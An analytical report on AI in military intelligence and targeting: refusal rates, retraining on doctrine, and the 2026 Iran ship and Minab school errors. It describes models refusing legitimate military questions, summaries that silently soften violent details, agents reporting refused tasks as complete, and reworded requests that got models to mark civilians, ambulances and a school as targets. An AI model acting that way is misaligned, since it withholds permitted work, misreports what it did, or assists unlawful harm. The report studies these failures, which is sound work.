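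These rates do not show how often models refuse in daily use, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If such questions made up 2% of a staff officer's requests, and a model refused 95% of them and nothing else, it would refuse 1.9% of all requests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but answered 94.3% of the ARMOR questions correctly, so it could have refused very few of the ARMOR questions. Johns and colleagues screened their questions to avoid violence.

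Wording also affects how often models answer. FitzGerald and colleagues had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and all 34 models answered a larger share of these. GPT-5.2's answer rate rose from 4.2% to 15.9%. The ranking of the models changed little, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells military models and the paper concludes that the military needs models trained from an early stage without the safety examples that cause these refusals. But it published an embarrassing figure for its own product, which makes the results more credible. The study predates GPT-6 and did not include government versions of commercial models.

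The deflection rates are probably too low, because the scoring software looked for deflections only among replies that contained a phrase such as "I can't". It counted vague replies without such a phrase as answers. The models that graded the flagged replies agreed with each other at least 98.6% of the time, but they did not grade the unflagged replies.

### Answers that hide what they leave out

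A refusal is easy to recognise, so an analyst who gets one can read the original report, ask a colleague or try another model. An evasive answer takes longer to recognise because it may contain several paragraphs of correct but useless text, and a new analyst may not realise that a better answer exists.

A softened summary could be even worse. Suppose an intercepted caller says that his men shot four prisoners behind a clinic and will shoot the rest on Thursday. A model trained to avoid graphic violence might summarise this as "tensions and reported casualties near a medical facility". Nothing in that summary is false, but a commander who reads it does not learn that there are prisoners to rescue before Thursday.

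The two failures also take different amounts of work to repair. If a model openly refuses 50 of 1,000 intercepts, linguists who spend ten minutes on each can handle them in about eight hours. If it softens ten without indicating it, someone has to review all 1,000 to find them, which takes about 167 hours at the same rate.

Refusals can also go unnoticed when software runs the model without a person watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated security agent may encounter a refusal, fail silently and report the task as complete. A program that summarises thousands of reports overnight could drop the refused ones from the morning digest. To prevent this, the program should check that the number of summaries matches the number of reports, and send every refusal or blank reply to a person.

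Neither study measured softening in summaries, so its frequency is unknown. To measure it, researchers could take reports that contain violent details, write matching versions with equally important but harmless details, and compare how many of each the model leaves out. Until then, a military could require the model to flag anything it omits for safety reasons. This would help with deliberate omissions, but not with those the model fails to flag.

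### Models that mark targets too readily

Safety training can also fail to stop requests that it should. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which commercial models marked military targets in drone and satellite images. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, based two of its three exercises on the war in Ukraine and used mostly generated images. The third used real satellite images of Minab. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) puts the number of models at 14, from eight developers.

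Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, reports that when plainly asked to find targets in drone images, GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target 6% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 71% of the time. Describing the task differently overcame most refusals. No separate filter blocked any of the requests.

Those rates include tanks and other lawful targets, so a high rate is not in itself a failure for a military user. More seriously, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. In another exercise, models reported whether people were visible, strikes followed, and most models kept reporting after they saw images of the casualties.

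In the Minab exercise, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when asked plainly, but they did so in 28–41% of trials when Vals AI changed the task description. They may therefore have scored perfectly on the plain request because they declined the task, not because they recognised the school. If so, a military that removed the refusals would expose the mistake.

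War games point to a similar weakness. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the simulations run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Models may act differently when they treat a scenario as a game, but military planners run war games to prepare for real decisions.

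Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether their choices complied with the law of war, or how they perform in US military workflows. It did not ask the models to order strikes, which they typically refuse to do. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered general-purpose models too slow for live targeting. Anthropic responded that the requests broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on changes covering drones.

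Together, the two sets of tests suggest that refusals are more closely related to how a request sounds than to the harm it could do. The tests used different models, so they don't prove that any single model would both decline a veteran's question about enemy tactics and draw a box around an ambulance.

### The case for keeping limits

Enemies also use commercial models. Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) also disrupted users working on surveillance and conventional weapons. It has since added filters against weapons development, but acknowledges in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that these will be imperfect because the same engineering skills have peaceful uses.

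Campbell and colleagues object that such limits fall mainly on defenders, since attackers can choose models without them. Anyone can download DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered the most military questions. But an enemy who switches to an open model may lose capability. When Anthropic asked models where photographs had been taken, the open model Kimi K3 was typically off by 385 km and Claude Mythos Preview by 37 km. The Iran-linked operation used Claude even though open models were available, which suggests that it gained something from Claude.

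Limits can also protect a military from its own mistakes. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel* that when the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its chatbot was asked about killing two survivors of a boat strike and called such an order "unambiguously illegal". A chatbot is no substitute for a military lawyer, and its answer depends on the facts in the question. Still, a planner would be better off with a model that gives that warning than with one that no longer does. FitzGerald and colleagues want no refusals of legitimate military questions, but they also think military models should keep many other safety behaviours.

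However, refusals are a weak way to control a government. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Even if Claude was only the interface, as Defense One argues, its safety training did not keep it out of targeting. Contracts also have gaps. Peter Asaro, who studies autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision does not cover systems that produce long target lists for a person to approve.

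### Government versions

Some suppliers offer separate models for officials. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, and a person familiar with it said it could work with top secret material, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic says these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and understand intelligence documents better. It also says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Anthropic's *Claude for government* still lists them for classified networks, although the Pentagon has been moving its own classified work to other suppliers.

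A public model might decline to summarise a report marked secret because the marking suggests a leak. Dropping that refusal makes sense on a network built for secret reports, but Anthropic's promise does not imply that Claude Gov also answers more questions about explosives or ambushes. Models can also get different results on the same safety tests, and Anthropic's announcement gives no refusal rates.

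A secure network makes some refusals unnecessary because it controls who can log in. An authorised analyst should be able to get a full translation of a threat, including the violent parts. The model should still refuse to help officials attack an ambulance, because authorised access does not make the attack lawful. Before buying a government version of a model, a military should measure how often it refuses lawful work and how often it complies with requests that the law of war forbids. It should repeat both tests after every update, since a change that improves one rate can worsen the other.

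## Whether retraining on military data closes the gap

Retraining on military material aims to add knowledge, which makes it a bigger change than a government version with fewer refusals. In published tests, it taught small models vocabulary and doctrine, and in one case halved their errors. But a large general model usually did as well or better without the training. The tests also contained no intercepts, wartime reports or deliberate deception.

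### From doctrine to a trained model

The SALUTE project by Park and colleagues shows each step of retraining. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained it in three stages.

For continued pretraining, Park and colleagues collected 8,119 publications from the US armed services and the Department of War, removed duplicates, and dropped the 15% of passages that a scoring model rated lowest. They then trained the model to predict the remaining 107 million tokens. They mixed in about 10 million tokens of ordinary web text because a model trained only on new material tends to lose older skills.

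For fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, generated about 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from the publications and ten years of official defence news. One pair covers the six steps of dynamic targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). General examples mattered here too. Without them, the average score on general tests fell from 61.7 to 56.0, and accuracy on military multiple-choice questions fell from 85.1% to 81.6%.

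*Preference training.* The model received a better and a worse answer to the same question, and training made the better one relatively more likely:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the better answer − change in log-probability of the worse answer))

The changes are measured from the model before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 here, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Qwen3-30B wrote the worse answers for 19,000 military pairs, each answer with a realistic fault such as a missing condition or an unsupported claim.

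| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5% | 60.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 85.1% | 63.5 |
| After preference training (Salute-LLM) | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own chat version | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 92.2% | 72.3 |

After retraining on military data, the share of wrong multiple-choice answers fell from 28% to 14%. Some of that improvement came from learning how to answer questions, which Alibaba's chat version had also learned. Salute-LLM's share of wrong answers was about nine percentage points lower than that version's.

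The last stage added only nine correct answers out of 973, which could be due to chance. Continued pretraining also added little when combined with the other stages, since a version without it still scored 84.6%. The whole process took about three days on two or three Nvidia B200 processors, so a military could easily afford to repeat it.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are public, in English and largely American, that they relied heavily on automatic generation and grading, and that they tried only models of one size. The test may also favour both leading models. Qwen3-30B wrote both the test questions and the training examples, so Salute-LLM was tested on questions much like those it was trained on. GPT-5 then removed questions that it classed as invalid or too easy, including any whose official answer it marked as wrong, which probably raised its own score. Five practitioners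 from a defence company checked 400 of the remaining questions and accepted them all, but this doesn't rule out bias, because valid questions can still favour one model.

### How EdgeRunner could match GPT-5

FitzGerald and colleagues skipped continued pretraining. They used language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million training records, most of them similar in kind to SALUTE's question pairs, and fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the records. They compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5 on four tests at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The table shows the results at medium effort.

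| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | Tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Win |

A tie means the difference could be due to chance, so one model may still be better. The company publishes only relative errors, so 39% more errors could mean 7% wrong answers instead of 5%, or 56% instead of 40%. It keeps the questions secret, but military staff can ask to audit the tests.

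On the 5,000-question test, which gives the most precise comparison, the error counts of EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 differed by about 5% at each level of effort. But the same automated process produced the training records, this test and two of the others, though the company removed close duplicates and Army officers checked the questions. A former Army specialist wrote the cyber test from scratch, and there EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 at low and medium effort and slightly fewer at high effort.

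FitzGerald and colleagues did not publish military scores for the original gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The original model may already have been close to GPT-5 on these questions.

The SALUTE and EdgeRunner results can both be right. EdgeRunner started from a larger model, trained it on about six times as many examples and tested it on different questions. The size of a test also affects what counts as parity. Salute-LLM made 79% more errors than GPT-5, a clear difference on 973 questions, but a gap of that size would probably count as a tie on a test with 142. Both projects compared their models with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, so their models may be further behind newer general models.

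### The Army's experience

In 2022, Army analysts used a small open model to summarise documents from a large experiment, and it handled jargon and descriptions of equipment poorly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* describes how the Army's Research and Analysis Center then built three generations of a model called TRACLM.

The first generation of the model learned from raw doctrine and could not reliably follow instructions. The second also trained on general questions and answers, but handled follow-up questions badly. For the third, the team turned the doctrine into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs and added 300,000 general ones. Scores on 577 Army exam questions rose from 31% to 58% and then 70%. Each new generation also started from a better base model, so training explains only part of the rise. The third started from Mistral 7B,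 and Mistral's own chat version of that model scored 61%.

In one exchange, training on military data helped TRACLM correctly identify two of the Army's numbered classes of supply, Class III as fuel and Class V as ammunition. Zephyr, a general model also built on Mistral 7B, described them as consumables and repair parts, a mistake that could send spare parts to a tank unit that needs shells.

In the same exchange, TRACLM listed eight principles of sustainment but gave "awareness" where the Army's 2019 doctrine has "integration". The model had learned the subject well enough that its developers missed the error and praised its "perfect recall".

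Newer general models also catch up quickly. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as TRACLM and had no Army training, scored 73% on the exam questions. Its three-point lead over TRACLM could be chance, but TRACLM's training had not given it an advantage on the exam. TRACLM was still much better at judging whether one sentence follows another in military text, scoring 86% against Llama 3's 59%. If Scale AI published test results for Defense Llama, which is built on Llama 3, they might show whether military training helps a newer model more.

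### Gains that shrink on unfamiliar material

In other fields, specialised training often helps most on material that resembles the training examples. The encyclopedia reader and the Pashto transcription model described earlier both did much worse when the material changed.

Training can also damage existing skills, as it did in the map tests by Truong and colleagues. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full training runs to find good settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the weights. In two otherwise identical runs, raising it tenfold led to about four and a half times as many errors on the combat arms questions.

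Retrieval avoids this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights. When Park and colleagues let Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-8B search their military documents, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.9%. Salute-LLM scored 86.0% without searching and answered about ten times faster. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval cannot fully replace training.

That conclusion is too strong for most military uses. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed the passages the questions were based on from the searchable documents, but a staff officer's search tool would normally contain the relevant manual. Retrieval still leaves errors, as it did in the legal research tools, so the most useful comparison would include a trained model that can also search. Park and colleagues did not test that combination.

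### What training can and cannot fix

Training works well for vocabulary and message formats because they repeat. A model that has seen thousands of nine-line strike requests can learn that the fourth value is an elevation. It could learn the layout of a target folder the same way, given enough completed folders.

Training can also add recent facts. One SALUTE question was why Secretary Hegseth thinks insisting on spotless records harms the military. Salute-LLM, trained on recent defence news, answered well. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-8B named the previous secretary and asked for more context, and Llama 3.1 8B did not answer the question. But this news will go out of date too, and a search could have supplied the same article.

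Much of what experienced staff know never reaches a document. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a Scale AI employee who had worked at the Pentagon's AI centre gave the example of a rerouted aircraft. The reason for the change was in a chat system, so nobody had collected it. A model trained on the flight records would learn that aircraft change course but not why. This supports Markoff's argument that manuals alone cannot teach a model to plan a raid.

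*Calibration.* The SALUTE, EdgeRunner and TRACLM studies do not measure whether training makes a model's confidence more reliable, and the training method could make it less reliable. SALUTE's question writer produced only questions that the source passage could answer, but the model had to learn the answers without seeing the passage. Such training rewards the model for stating facts it does not already know, so it may learn to answer confidently in similar cases where it has no basis for an answer. SALUTE's test also gave Llama a lower score for not answering the question about Hegseth. Some of the calibration methods described earlier worked on unfamiliar questions, so a military could add training examples in which "I don't know" is the right answer.

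*New situations.* Military training data describe past operations and planned procedures, so they can't show that a barracks became a school last month or what a new enemy drone sounds like on a recording. Even a model retrained every month could be up to a month out of date. Israel's model trained on intercepted calls would be a better test of whether retraining helps with unfamiliar speech than any model trained on manuals, but its error rates are secret.

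A military could train a model on known deceptions, such as empty launchers parked beside a warehouse, but the enemy can then change them. Training on intercepts also means training on text that the enemy helped write, so a planted story could become part of the model's general knowledge instead of remaining in a report that an analyst can question.

### Training on classified data

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a US defence official told MIT Technology Review the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on secret data. The companies' models could already read secret documents but did not learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a model would go into an accredited data centre with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases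 and with a security clearance. The official said the first trials would use unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Retraining on secret files could help more than any retraining in the public studies, because those files contain intercept reports and completed target folders that the web lacks. Analysts' corrections would be especially useful, since they show which first impressions were wrong. Nobody has published a test of how much this training helps.

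The leakage risk arises because a model's weights don't separate information by who is allowed to see it, so anyone allowed to question the model might draw out something from any file it was trained on. A search tool, by contrast, can check a user's permissions before it passes on a report. Training a separate model for each group of users would help, but the number of models grows quickly. With ten secret programmes and staff cleared for different combinations of them, full separation could require up to 1,023 models (2¹⁰ − 1).

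A model could also reveal a secret that appears in none of its training documents. TRACLM's developers warn about "classification by compilation", where facts that are harmless separately become secret when combined. Although they trained TRACLM only on public material, they still asked other researchers to measure this risk.

Mistakes in training data are also harder to correct than mistakes in a searchable collection. If an agency discovers that an informant was a fabricator, as happened before the Iraq war, it can delete the informant's reports from the collection. To be sure of removing them from a model, it would have to go back to a copy from before the training and train it again without them.

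By September 2026 the Pentagon still lacked suitable computers for the secret part of the plan. Everyday use does not supply training data either. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil, which handles unclassified work, keeps users' data in its own environment and does not use that data to train models.

Frequent changes of supplier also reduce the value of training. Vincent reported that Michael wants several suppliers because the leading model can change within a month. The Pentagon can reuse the documents, question pairs and tests, but changes to one company's weights do not carry over to another's. If it had trained Claude on secret files, it would have had to repeat that training when it moved to ChatGPT and Grok. Retraining small models like Salute-LLM takes little computing power, but retraining a leading model takes far more, and staff would have to test each new version.

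### Working without the developer

A military that has only a model's weights can still carry out all three stages of training. Park and colleagues used Alibaba's published weights, FitzGerald and colleagues used OpenAI's, and the Army team used weights from Together Computer, Meta and Mistral.

Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, also retrained Meta's Llama on military data. In 2024 they described the result, ChatBIT, a model for intelligence work and military questions. They used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and about 100,000 military dialogues, less than half the size of SALUTE's training set. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not take back weights already downloaded. ChatBIT shows that a rival military can adapt an American model, but it does not show that the adapted model performs well, because the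 researchers did not explain how they measured performance.

A team that retrains a model without the developer's help lacks the original training data, so it has to protect the model's older skills with substitutes. Park and colleagues used public web text and general questions. The team also lacks the developer's private tests, so it may not notice damage in areas it doesn't think to check. FitzGerald and colleagues discovered only by running a mathematics test that their training had made the model worse at school mathematics at low reasoning effort.

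Retraining can also pass on errors from the training data. TRACLM sometimes generated text saying that OpenAI had created it, because the team had not removed such statements from a public set of training examples. That mistake is easy to spot, but a wrong radar frequency from the same kind of source would be harder to notice.

Stolen weights are harder to use than open ones. An open model usually comes with instructions, compatible software and a community of users who report faults. A thief might have none of these and might also lack the separate filters that run alongside a commercial model. Running a leading model would also require data-centre hardware. The thief would have to find and fix weaknesses alone, without the warnings and corrected versions that the developer can send its customers.

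A military with a model's weights can reduce refusals without asking anyone, as EdgeRunner did with its own model, but it has to find the side effects itself. Even the Pentagon has to negotiate for changes to a model it does not own. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a military version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected that wording in a draft and that the signed contract did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

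## The 2026 Iran war errors and the limits of human checking

Retraining, retrieval and better models would all leave some errors, so armed forces rely on people to catch the rest. People had trouble doing this in two publicly known cases during the 2026 war with Iran. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, and US missiles hit a primary school that a database still listed as part of a naval base. A language model is known to have made the key mistake only in the ship case, but in both cases people accepted official-looking information without asking where it came from.

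### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a US special operations analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it. One source called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

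Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the sequence of events. The analyst entered intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

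Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military planes were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints that passage. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and called off the boarding.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. Nobody has named the chatbot, which may have been a government system rather than a commercial model. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

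A manifest describes goods in a few words, and many parts for a nuclear programme also have ordinary uses. Vacuum pumps, for example, could go to a uranium enrichment plant or a food factory. When nuclear cargoes are rare, even an accurate model can raise more false alarms than true ones. If one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and a model recognises 99% of such cargoes but also raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, it would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones among 1,000 ships. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask a specialist, but not to board the ship.

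The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format. When people wrote these reports by hand, the format was a rough sign that someone had spent time on the evidence. Software can now produce the same format in seconds from an unchecked claim.

Officials learned about the AI only when they investigated, so the report probably did not mention it prominently. The Israeli audit of Arabic-language tools found the same omission in reports to senior leaders. A commander would have known what to check if the report had included a line such as "chatbot identified cargo; no specialist has confirmed."

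People did stop the operation, which counts in favour of human review, but they stopped it at the last moment. If a routine check made them look, it would probably catch the next such error too, but a lucky hunch might not. One near miss also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many intelligence reports analysts wrote with AI that spring, or how many other mistakes went unnoticed.

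### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

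Counts of the dead differ. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed.

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

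The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into why the label never changed. The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

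Bloomberg's September investigation drew on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's findings in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Its headline overstates them, since the officials listed reliance on AI as one cause among several. The table combines these two accounts with CNN's.

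| Chance to correct the record | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 | The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database | The Decoder |
| Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
| Databases warned that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" | Cohen |
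| Targeting staff could request vetting of the evidence, an optional step | It is unclear whether anyone did | The Decoder |
| Civilian-harm specialists could have reviewed the site | None did; Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one | Erfan |

Several of these opportunities came long before the war. The base was a fixed target, and staff had years to compare its entry with new satellite images. Time pressure on the first day therefore explains why nobody caught the error then, but not why it had lasted a decade.

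The first explanations were also confused. In March, one person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the target list identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Later reporting mostly supports the explanation that the entry for the naval base was outdated. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its inquiry. According to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a version to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October. An official told CNN that it was delayed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

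Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school. Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen found that by early July it had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

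### The disputed role of Maven and Claude

Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the strongest case that AI did not cause the error. His sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who build target lists over many years from intelligence and satellite photos. The base would have been a "deliberate target" from such a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In March, officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

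Bloomberg's account gives software a larger role. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

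Semafor's sources say people created and kept the false entry, while Bloomberg's say others wrongly assumed that software would catch it. Both could be true, and Palantir's reply is compatible with both. If checking the data was not Maven's job, staff who expected it to had misunderstood their own tool, and someone should have told them before the war. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the internal review, while Semafor published in March, before the inquiry reached Central Command.

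The sharper disagreement is over whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Both statements would be true if Maven took an existing database entry, ranked it highly and showed it to someone who approved it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, but his opinion is not evidence from the inquiry.

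Even in that case, the software could have made the old error more convincing. Just Security warns that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the outdated label into the strike plan by giving it a false appearance of careful analysis. A ranked list looks current even when its entries are old. An ordinary sorting program would have the same effect without Claude, and no public evidence shows that Claude wrote anything false about the school.

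Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human staff. A web search could have found the school, which according to Reuters appeared in Iranian business listings. That is a good reason to give a tool access to such sources, but a model with only the database entry would have repeated the error.

Image-recognition software might not prevent such errors either. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 show that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old and measure object recognition, not the performance of language models. Noticing a new wall around a building in two clear photographs is a different task and may be easier.

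Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which sometimes crash but, in his view, cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Supporting that comparison would require similar figures for strikes, and the little evidence available does not support it. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Reported harm rose after AI was introduced, but this does not prove that AI was the cause, because the number or type of strikes may also have changed.

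### Hallucination, old data or missing checks

The two incidents often appear together in arguments about AI in war, but they are evidence for different things.

| Possible failure | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Likely, in the broad sense of a false statement presented as fact | No public evidence |
| Outdated data | No sign of it | Strong evidence |
| Missing checks | Strong evidence: the report circulated before anyone confirmed the cargo | Strong evidence: no civilian-harm review, and vetting uncertain |
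| Time pressure | Possible, since a war was under way | Strong evidence: commanders bypassed warnings to get targets quickly |

Without the chatbot, the analyst would have had to read the manifest or ask someone who could, and the false identification might never have happened. In Minab, the database entry would have been just as wrong without Claude. Staff could not have prepared as many targets so fast without Maven, but a known naval base might well have been on the first day's list anyway.

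The ship case therefore gives some support to Khlaaf's warning about unreliable models, although the public does not know which model was used or what it wrote. The model may have invented a fact or drawn a poor conclusion from an ambiguous line. A program that compares each statement with its source could catch an invented item on the manifest, but it would miss a wrong inference from a real item, which the military needs a specialist to catch.

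The Minab case is weak evidence of hallucination but better evidence about reliance on software. Stale records can mislead both people and machines, and the one in this case misled people for years before Maven used a language model. The speed of modern targeting gives people less time to notice such errors and tempts them to assume that the software has already checked.

The accounts also contradict each other about warnings. CNN's sources say that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Bloomberg's sources say that staff expected a warning from Maven that never came. Both accounts could be true if one program gave a general warning about the age of the data and another failed to give a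 specific warning about this building. An automatic check could have saved the school if nobody received a specific warning, but more warnings will not help much if the main problem was that people ignored them.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

In the 1990s, psychologists studying pilots distinguished two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too easily. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as the analyst did with the chatbot's identification. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as Central Command staff may have done in Minab. Checking every statement a model makes prevents only errors of commission, because in an error of omission there is no statement to check.

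Whether a tool makes people more accurate overall depends on how often it is right and on how they react when it is wrong:

error rate with the tool = *a* × (errors when the tool is right) + (1 − *a*) × (errors when the tool is wrong)

Here *a* is the tool's accuracy. In an invented example, reviewers working alone misjudge 10% of targets. With a tool, they misjudge 3% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the tool is right 95% of the time, their error rate falls to about 6%. If it is right only 80% of the time, their error rate rises to about 14%, which is worse than having no tool. The tool reduces errors only if its accuracy is above about 88%.

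Distribution shift and automation bias can reinforce each other. Reviewers learn to trust a model on clear, typed reports, where it is usually right. When garbled intercepts arrive, the model's accuracy drops, but its answers look the same and reviewers keep trusting them. Lower confidence on unfamiliar data would give reviewers a reason to slow down, but a poorly calibrated model can stay just as confident.

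Clearer instructions to reviewers may help. In the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, fluent readers noticed many errors only once they knew what to look for. They were rating translations, not approving a machine's advice, so the experiment does not measure automation bias. It does suggest that "Approve this target?" is a poor question to ask a reviewer. "What is the date of the newest image, and does it show a separate entrance?" is much better, because the reviewer has to look at the image to answer it.

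Reviewers may also catch more errors if they write down what they think a building is before seeing the software's label, because they then have their own opinion to compare with it. If they see the label first, they may only look for evidence that it is right. Forming an opinion first takes longer, so a military might reserve this method for buildings near civilians and for claims that could start a war.

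The military could measure the effect with its own staff by planting known errors in realistic folders. It would assign the folders at random to reviewers with the tool, reviewers without it, and reviewers who must judge before they see its answer. If the tool raised the share of missed errors from 10% to 20%, about 200 independent decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. The folders should include both false statements and missing warnings, since a fix for one may not help with the other.

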